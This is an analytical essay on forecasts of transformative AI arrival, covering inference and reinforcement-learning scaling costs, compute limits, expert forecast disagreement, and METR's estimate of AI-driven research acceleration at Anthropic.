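Reasoning models also do better because they write long chains of thought before they answer. A company pays for this thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer thinking. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much better Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote no more than the older model, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

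| Test | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH test, the longer chains of thought were 30 times the original length and cost 30 times as much. Increasing thinking time from almost nothing to a minute was affordable, but 80,000 Hours pointed out that there weren't enough chips in the world to give ordinary users 10 or 100 minutes. On this view, much of the improvement in 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain.

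The cost of running agents also made METR's time horizons look less impressive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as a human engineer. OpenAI's older o3 model cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. If hourly costs kept rising, AI would become able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them. Ord called the evidence moderate and suspected that the OpenAI figures were too high, because METR had estimated them from an earlier model's prices.

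Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argued instead that agents were using far more computing power mainly because they were doing bigger jobs, which also cost more when people do them. In Redwood's analysis of METR's data, as Wiblin reports it, the cost of a successful AI attempt stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer.

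Part of the disagreement comes from Ord's method. He divides the budget a model needs for each task by the model's time horizon, but that budget must also cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon but needs a $20 budget because its longest successes replace five hours of human work. Ord's method gives $10 an hour, although even those longest successes cost only $4 per hour of human work replaced. Redwood's approach is better for judging whether companies can afford the work AI completes.

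Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that high prices don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million tokens (words or word fragments) in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token was more expensive by then, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but this may overstate the savings on real work, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

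In July 2026 Wiblin withdrew the claim that the cost of reasoning would soon hold AI back. When AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could spend 30 times as much on an important task before a person became cheaper. The extra spending wouldn't always help, because more attempts help only with tasks that a model sometimes completes. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks where a model's average success rate is 50%, it always succeeds at a third, sometimes at another third and never at the rest.

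Cost may still matter for AI research. METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better value than AI agents. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder called the early results underwhelming, but noted that the newest models could change them.

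### The cost of reinforcement learning

If longer thinking was too expensive, companies could instead spend more on training. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this would soon stop working too. He started from two charts OpenAI published with o1. They showed that 100 times more thinking raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

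Ord then compared this with pre-training, which had grown about 100-fold between one numbered GPT model and the next. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more thinking gives a benefit similar to that 100-fold growth. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so matching one GPT-sized jump would take six instead of three, or a millionfold increase.

Companies had managed large increases in computation for reinforcement learning only because they started from almost nothing. The table extends Ord's example of a model that at first uses 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

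| Reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training | Total training computation (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2 times |

The early steps add little to the total cost, but the later ones multiply it by almost ten. Ord thought xAI had reached the third row by July 2025 and that its rivals weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

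Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. During most of pre-training, each token can teach it about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 90% and 0.08 when p is 99%. An AI that is already fairly reliable therefore learns very little from each further attempt, which is awkward because most jobs need high reliability.

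Ord cautioned that the calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that trainers may be able to raise it by giving partial credit. He added that one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment.

Epoch AI considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the cost. In one experiment, at much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Several researchers also told 80,000 Hours that Ord's comparison missed the main benefit of reinforcement learning, which was that it made longer software tasks possible. Older models almost never completed tasks that take people much more than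 ten minutes, however long their reasoning was.

Ord had also assumed that growth in pre-training was over. But in 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, which Wiblin believes was trained from scratch and is larger than any earlier model. On Anthropic's own index of ability, the release brought about six months of progress at the earlier rate in only three months. Progress returned to that earlier rate over the next two months, so the jump may recur only when a company can afford to train a still larger model.

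The forecast of a slowdown has done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same trend, guessed that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 time horizons were still doubling about every four months, and the best models had reached the top of the range that METR could measure. AI companies have repeatedly found another method to scale up, or a more efficient way to use the old one. Ord's argument gives no reason to think they have run out of such improvements, even if he is right that each method runs into diminishing returns.

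### Learning on the job

Patel expected a wait for a different reason. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that big companies hadn't reorganised their work around language models because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of them, not because managers were cautious. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. A new employee learns from corrections and is much more useful after six months, but a model stops improving almost at once. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

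In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to prepare a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a white-collar worker by 2032.

AI companies were paying for training exercises that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that these exercises were pointless if models would soon learn such things by themselves, and that if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

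Coding agents became widely useful that same month, and Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning that could explain it. So AI can do a lot of paid work without continual learning. Patel's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that training skills in advance, though wasteful, is enough to automate AI research. Automated researchers might then solve continual learning much sooner than people would.

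The lack of this ability still makes METR's results look better than they should. METR compares AI with professionals who have never seen the software. Wiblin suggests that someone who works on it every day might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. If that held for all of them, a 20-hour time horizon would shrink to two hours. At one doubling every four months, AI would take about 13 months to make up the tenfold difference, so on these assumptions the missing ability would cause a delay of about a year in software. The delay could be much longer in work where experience matters more or where AI is improving more slowly.

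### Limits on chips, power and money

AI has grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. 80,000 Hours calculated that, if this continues, AI will use a very large share of all three by 2032. The next model might then cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors would want strong evidence that it could replace human labour. That makes 2028 to 2032 a critical period. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, progress should slow to the pace at which the world can build chip factories and improve chips.

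Wiblin's figures allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. The computing power available for AI has been tripling each year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. If chips improve at the pace that price trend implies, and AI can no longer take chips from other uses, the computing power available for AI would grow about 1.7-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take a little over four years instead of two.

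Events in 2026 made this limit look more real. The cost of renting an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and the middle of 2026, even though newer and better chips were on sale. Money looks less likely to run short first, given how fast AI companies' revenue has grown. *METR Time Horizons* suggests one way around the limit. If AI's abilities are growing as fast as it reports, they may depend less on adding chips than forecasters had assumed.

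The argument changes the shape of a forecast more than the chance of arrival by 2035. It concentrates probability in the years before about 2032 and spreads the rest over a long period afterwards.

### How the forecasts scored

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. His own formal forecasts date from August 2025, when he joined LEAP, a panel that regularly asks for predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most.

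| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026, on course for Todd's figure in October |

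Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come shortly before very large ones.

In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents underestimated how well AI would use a computer, forecasting 60% when the result was 72.6%. Todd's August forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025, so some of the caution of mid-2025 had made predictions worse.

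The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027 because he expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

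People disagree about how much this matters for AGI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said that such a result was the time to panic. He objects to people who replace each warning sign with a harder one once AI reaches it. In July, before the Millennium result, Wiblin had decided to take superhuman mathematics for granted and watch whether AI could run a café or a shop.

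Both have a point, because the results weaken one doubt but not another. If reinforcement learning and longer thinking had been close to their limits, progress should have slowed first in mathematics and coding, where companies relied on them most. Instead it sped up, which is strong evidence against Ord's forecast of diminishing returns. But mathematics is also the easiest subject to check. Ord's account of narrow learning predicts success there, and that success is little evidence of whether AI can learn an ordinary job.

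### What still supports a later date

By July 2026 Wiblin expected AGI about a year sooner than he had before. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but he now found that imaginable, and 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

Besides the limits on chips and the uncertain transfer of skills, he mentions that AI is weak at learning from a few examples and at handling situations far from its training. Nobody knows how many human skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might need the judgement of the best researchers, or mediocre judgement might suffice if there are enough fast copies of the AI.

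These doubts apply mainly to demanding milestones such as TED-AI and the full automation of remote work, and give much less reason to expect a long wait for an Automated Coder. They are also hard to turn into dates because nobody has a good measure of how quickly the remaining gaps are closing. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was far off. He considered its arrival in one to four years consistent with existing trends.

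## Toby Ord's case for very wide distributions

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will arrive. He raised several of the technical doubts of 2025, but he doesn't conclude from them that it will arrive late.

1. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and years of discussion haven't settled it.
2. None of them can be confident of seeing further than the others. When two equally able people disagree, each has the clearer view about half the time, and many of them draw on fields that the others can't judge.
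3. Most of them already hold wide distributions, and the group as a whole has a wider one than any typical member.
4. So a reasonable person's distribution should be very wide too.

### Ord's own forecast

Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's. He chose this milestone because most preparation has to take effect before then. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2126, or 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. These figures imply roughly a 30% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2038, and 40% between 2038 and 2126.

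Some readers objected that this milestone is vague and that its parts could come years apart. Ord replied that he knew of no more precise one that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast when 99% of remote jobs would be automated, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline for preparing.

The second forecast would be very uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than a year, 50% that it is less than 4 years and 75% that it is less than 10. A forecast for a milestone as demanding as Ord's should therefore be somewhat wider than a forecast for knowledge work.

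Ord's main evidence that experts hold wide distributions is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts, which has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that reaches past 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. He admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to a summary of "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

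Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival before the next presidential term ends in January 2033. Ord's percentiles imply roughly 30% by then, though for a somewhat harder milestone. A government that accepts Ord's case for a wide distribution still has to decide where most of the probability lies.

### Averaging Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil

Ord's clearest example comes from *AI Timelines*, the 2023 dialogue in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. He points out that their probability curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and that they overlap a good deal. Cotra gave a 25% chance that events would move at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's median scenario, and a 15% chance that they would move at least as slowly as in Erdil's.

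Part of the stretching comes from how the forecasters allowed for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo thought delays might add about three years to a forecast built from imagined steps, but were no reason to discount a trend. Cotra and Erdil were more inclined to multiply the whole wait. Adding three years only moves the distribution later, while multiplying the wait also widens it.

Ord considers it reasonable to mix the three forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each date. The published figures are enough to do this for 2027. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%, which average to about 25%.

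The figures for later dates in the table below assume that Ord's remark about shape is literally true, so the curves differ only in the length of the median wait. One person's published figures can then be used to estimate those missing for another. Erdil, for example, gave a one-in-three chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. The resulting estimates are rough, as the original graphs were.

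| By the end of | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 20% | 6% | 25% |
| 2030 | 65% | 34% | 13% | 37% |
| 2036 | 75% | 50% | 21% | 49% |
| 2063 | over 80% | 74% | 50% | about 70% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2037, close to Ord's own median. Averaging the three medians instead would give 19 years, or late 2042, and leave out the one-in-four chance of arrival by 2027.

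Kokotajlo's forecast accounts for two-thirds of that one-in-four chance. The forecaster most confident of early arrival largely determines the average for the first years, so the result depends on whose forecasts are included. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* describes a 2022 tournament that asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would believe this by 2030. Adding the superforecasters as a fourth forecast lowers the average for 2030 from 37% to 28%.

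The average also depends on when people gave their forecasts. In 2022 Cotra published a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Using her 2022 figure would lower the three-person average for 2030 to 31%. In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI advised extra caution about such averages because they combine predictions of slightly different things.

### When disagreement is a reason for doubt

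The 2023 dialogue shows that experts do disagree. Three people answered the same question with whole curves, and their medians differed tenfold. Ord's argument depends on this disagreement and would fail if experts were only quoting different parts of similar curves.

More argument would probably not have settled Cotra and Kokotajlo's disagreement either. Cotra gave his scenario a 25% chance and he gave it 50%, a gap she said was about one bit of evidence, or roughly enough to double the odds. Evidence that weak is easy to find and hard to argue about. When so little separates two able people, neither has much reason to dismiss the other. That is good evidence for Ord's claim that nobody can be sure of seeing further than others.

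Some forecasters still deserve more weight than others. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because she thought they understood the main arguments as deeply as she did and had much more experience with the newest systems. Track records matter too. Erdil greatly underestimated AI revenue in 2023, so readers can fairly give his forecast from that year less weight.

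Averaging forecasts can also count the same opinion twice. Erdil told the other two that he gave even odds to a model like theirs, in which computing power largely determines when AI arrives. If that model was right, he would more or less agree with Cotra. His forecast was therefore already a mixture of her forecast and a much later one, so averaging it with hers counts her view again.

The experts are also not independent, since they read one another and react to the same news. Convergence Analysis warns that forecasts may resemble each other because of information cascades, in which people adopt each other's conclusions and each adoption looks like new support. In 2025 the forecasters FutureSearch compared largely moved together to later dates, and in 2026 to earlier ones. The comparison's author adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision,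 because they should make any revision they can foresee at once. He still felt he knew which way his own would go.

If ten forecasters share most of their evidence, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and the spread among their forecasts understates the real uncertainty. This dependence is a reason to trust their average less and to favor a wide distribution.

Some of the spread in surveys is noise. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they could do so in every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but Convergence Analysis reports that the median dates differed by more than 60 years. Answers that depend so much on wording give little reason to widen a forecast.

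### Whether 2026 should have narrowed the range

Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before transformative AI arrives, but he notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. The gap between their medians shrank from 36 years in 2023 to about 15 in early 2026, if Erdil still held his date from April 2025. If disagreement justifies a wide range, this should have narrowed it somewhat, but Ord doesn't say by how much.

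Erdil's two-part view helps to show how new evidence changes a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast case, in which present methods are enough, and a slow case, in which the wait lasts many decades. If the progress seen in 2026 is three times as likely in the fast case, the chance of the slow case falls from 50% to 25%. The median moves much earlier, but the 80% interval still ends well inside the slow case, because it leaves out only the latest 10% of the probability. The interval would end before the slow case only if the evidence were more than nine times as likely in the fast case.

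Such strong evidence probably doesn't exist yet for a milestone like Ord's. Wiblin points out that an Epoch index of about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before. But he also points out that AI companies' staff spend a shrinking share of their time on coding, where AI is strongest, and that their messier work could take many years longer to automate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events have kept fairly close to the pace of *AI 2027*, which few people who expected slow progress would have predicted. But the largest changes in that scenario come in its later stages, which nobody can check yet.

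In July 2026 Ord's median was still 2038. He couldn't rule out arrival within nine months, but he had several reasons to expect a longer wait. AI keeps rising from poor to nearly perfect scores on each new benchmark, and nobody knows whether it has one more layer of ability to gain or ten. He also argued that an AI using reinforcement learning would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

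He also thought that a superintelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Senior jobs require relationships, trust and knowledge of how an organisation works, and some lessons, such as how to get through a business cycle, take years to learn however clever the learner is. He guessed that this could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Ord was impressed that AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. But he said AI hadn't shown it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. AI produced much larger results that autumn, but it was still mostly answering questions people had posed, so those results only partly meet his objection.

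Even so, an unchanged median became harder to defend during 2026. Ord argues that people should give weight to well-informed peers, and by July most of those who had revised their dates that year had moved them earlier. A forecaster who followed his reasoning would probably have moved the median a few years earlier and kept a long tail.

### Planning for early or late arrival

Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early arrival. He says they should prepare for it more than its probability alone would justify, because it would come when the world is least ready. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. One reader doubted this, because research on problems other than AI's goals seldom explains how to solve them if AI comes soon.

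Another reader accepted the case for wide forecasts but argued that most people in the field should still concentrate on early arrival. Few people work on these problems now, so each person's work counts for more. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less. Work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reader thought work aimed at late arrival was less likely to be useful if AI comes early. The reader also expected AI sooner than Ord does, giving a 25% chance that it would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

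Ord agrees that work on early arrival has special advantages, and that the shortage of people now can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thinks people exaggerate that risk. A book takes about five years to have real influence, so if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He said in July that losing even half the value would be acceptable for a project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

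A simple formula shows how much depends on the value of early work. Let p be the chance of early arrival. Let L be the value of early-focused work if AI comes early, divided by the value of late-focused work if it comes late. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, early-focused work is the better choice when

p × L > 1 − p

L has to be more than 4 with Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, but only more than 1 with the reader's 50%. If early-focused work is still half as useful as late-focused work when AI comes late, Ord's threshold drops from 4 to 2. Someone could accept Ord's probabilities and still follow the reader's advice if work on early arrival is a few times as valuable as work on late arrival, though nobody has measured whether it is.

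Ord argues that people across the field should specialise. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, while others found organisations, train students or work their way up in government. Similarly, a town beside a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there are ten years to build them. He advises those planning for late arrival not to tailor their work too closely to today's companies and politicians. By 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on, and other companies may lead in AI.

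## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

Most forecasts of very early transformative AI rely on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and the research produces better AI. If that loop kept accelerating without a growing supply of chips, it would be a software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the usual case for transformative AI in much less than ten years depends on such a speed-up, because AI's effect on the world would have to start growing about ten times as fast as it does now. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project over this speed-up affects their forecast dates more than any other disagreement between them.

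In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

### Erdil's reasons for doubt

Erdil argues that a researcher's job is about as messy as other office work, so AI won't master it much sooner. He also thinks software research needs experiments and data as well as thought. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results, and the acceleration would fade.

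Erdil's other reason is that most important innovations seem to take large experiments to discover and do nothing for small models. Forecasting models usually assume that better software reduces the computing power needed for AI of every size by the same factor. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious, but it became crucial once models grew.

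A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't train the larger models needed to benefit from the next such idea. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from scaling up a handful of ideas like this one. If so, past software progress depended on more chips, and software alone would achieve less than the historical figures imply.

Erdil concedes that these arguments are not very strong. If all three fail, he thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not, so his 10% estimate implies roughly an 80% chance that at least one of them holds. That seems high for weak arguments, though if the three are independent, each needs only about a 40% chance of being right.

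### When the loop would accelerate

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model already accounts for the need to run experiments. But research taste can still improve when the number of chips is fixed, and a company with better taste learns more from the same chips.

The loop then depends on two numbers. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the value of an experiment by 2^m because the AI's taste has improved. The same doubling makes further gains 2^β times harder to find. It follows from the model's equations that

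growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

Growth accelerates if m is larger than β and slows if m is smaller. The table uses illustrative values and sets the first doubling time to 1.

| m − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 |
| 0 | the same length | 10 |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 |

In 38% of the December 2025 simulations, research taste improved faster than ideas became harder to find. In most simulations, then, the loop would have slowed down if the supply of chips had stopped growing. The 38% is not directly comparable with Erdil's 10%, because he also required a tenfold speed-up by 2035. An accelerating loop might start too late to meet that deadline, and a slowing one could still begin with a burst of very fast progress.

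### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also made their medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half.

The main reason was faster progress in coding. METR had revised its tests, and the new version showed a steeper trend, which the latest models continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

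Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had seen AI do many months' worth of work on software projects whose results were easy to check. But he pointed out that most research at AI companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgement, and AI's judgement was improving more slowly.

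Greenblatt also asked an AI to improve something that experts had already optimised well. It achieved what a strong professional might achieve in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, which is close to what Erdil means by messy work. But Greenblatt added that much progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a great deal. AI can therefore speed up research well before it can replace a researcher.

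By August the AI Futures Project had added two new ways of dating an Automated Coder, because nobody could say what time horizon one would need. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

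wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gets May 2028. The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

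| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | February 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The starting figure of 1.04 is the lowest uplift in a METR study, which found a range of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these estimates were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said a fourfold speed-up of all their work was very unlikely. Such a speed-up would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed.

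Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

The doubling time matters as much as the starting point, and the evidence for it is weaker. The estimate relies on a figure reported by Anthropic's staff, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the 4 was an average from a later survey. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence. Kokotajlo replies that exaggeration distorts the trend only if it is growing.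 He also used a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the roughly 3.5 months the surveys implied after he adjusted for an unusually strong new model.

The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the same model of AI progress turned them into dates, so the agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would have been. It also didn't bring the three forecasters together. They gave these all-things-considered dates for an Automated Coder:

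| August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The AI Futures Project also changed its account of the feedback loop in August. A better algorithm has no effect until a company trains a model with it, and including this delay made very fast acceleration less likely. But Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers.

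### What METR measured at Anthropic

Surveys and coding tests give only indirect evidence about whether AI research can speed itself up. METR published a more direct estimate on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

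The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
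| With every developer's models included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It suggested two possible reasons why the result was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than rivals' models.

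METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

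The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

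Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gave the company some interest in appearing fast. But METR made its own assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and judged that the company's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

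### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If better software supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute and training runs keep growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If it supplied two-thirds, software has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

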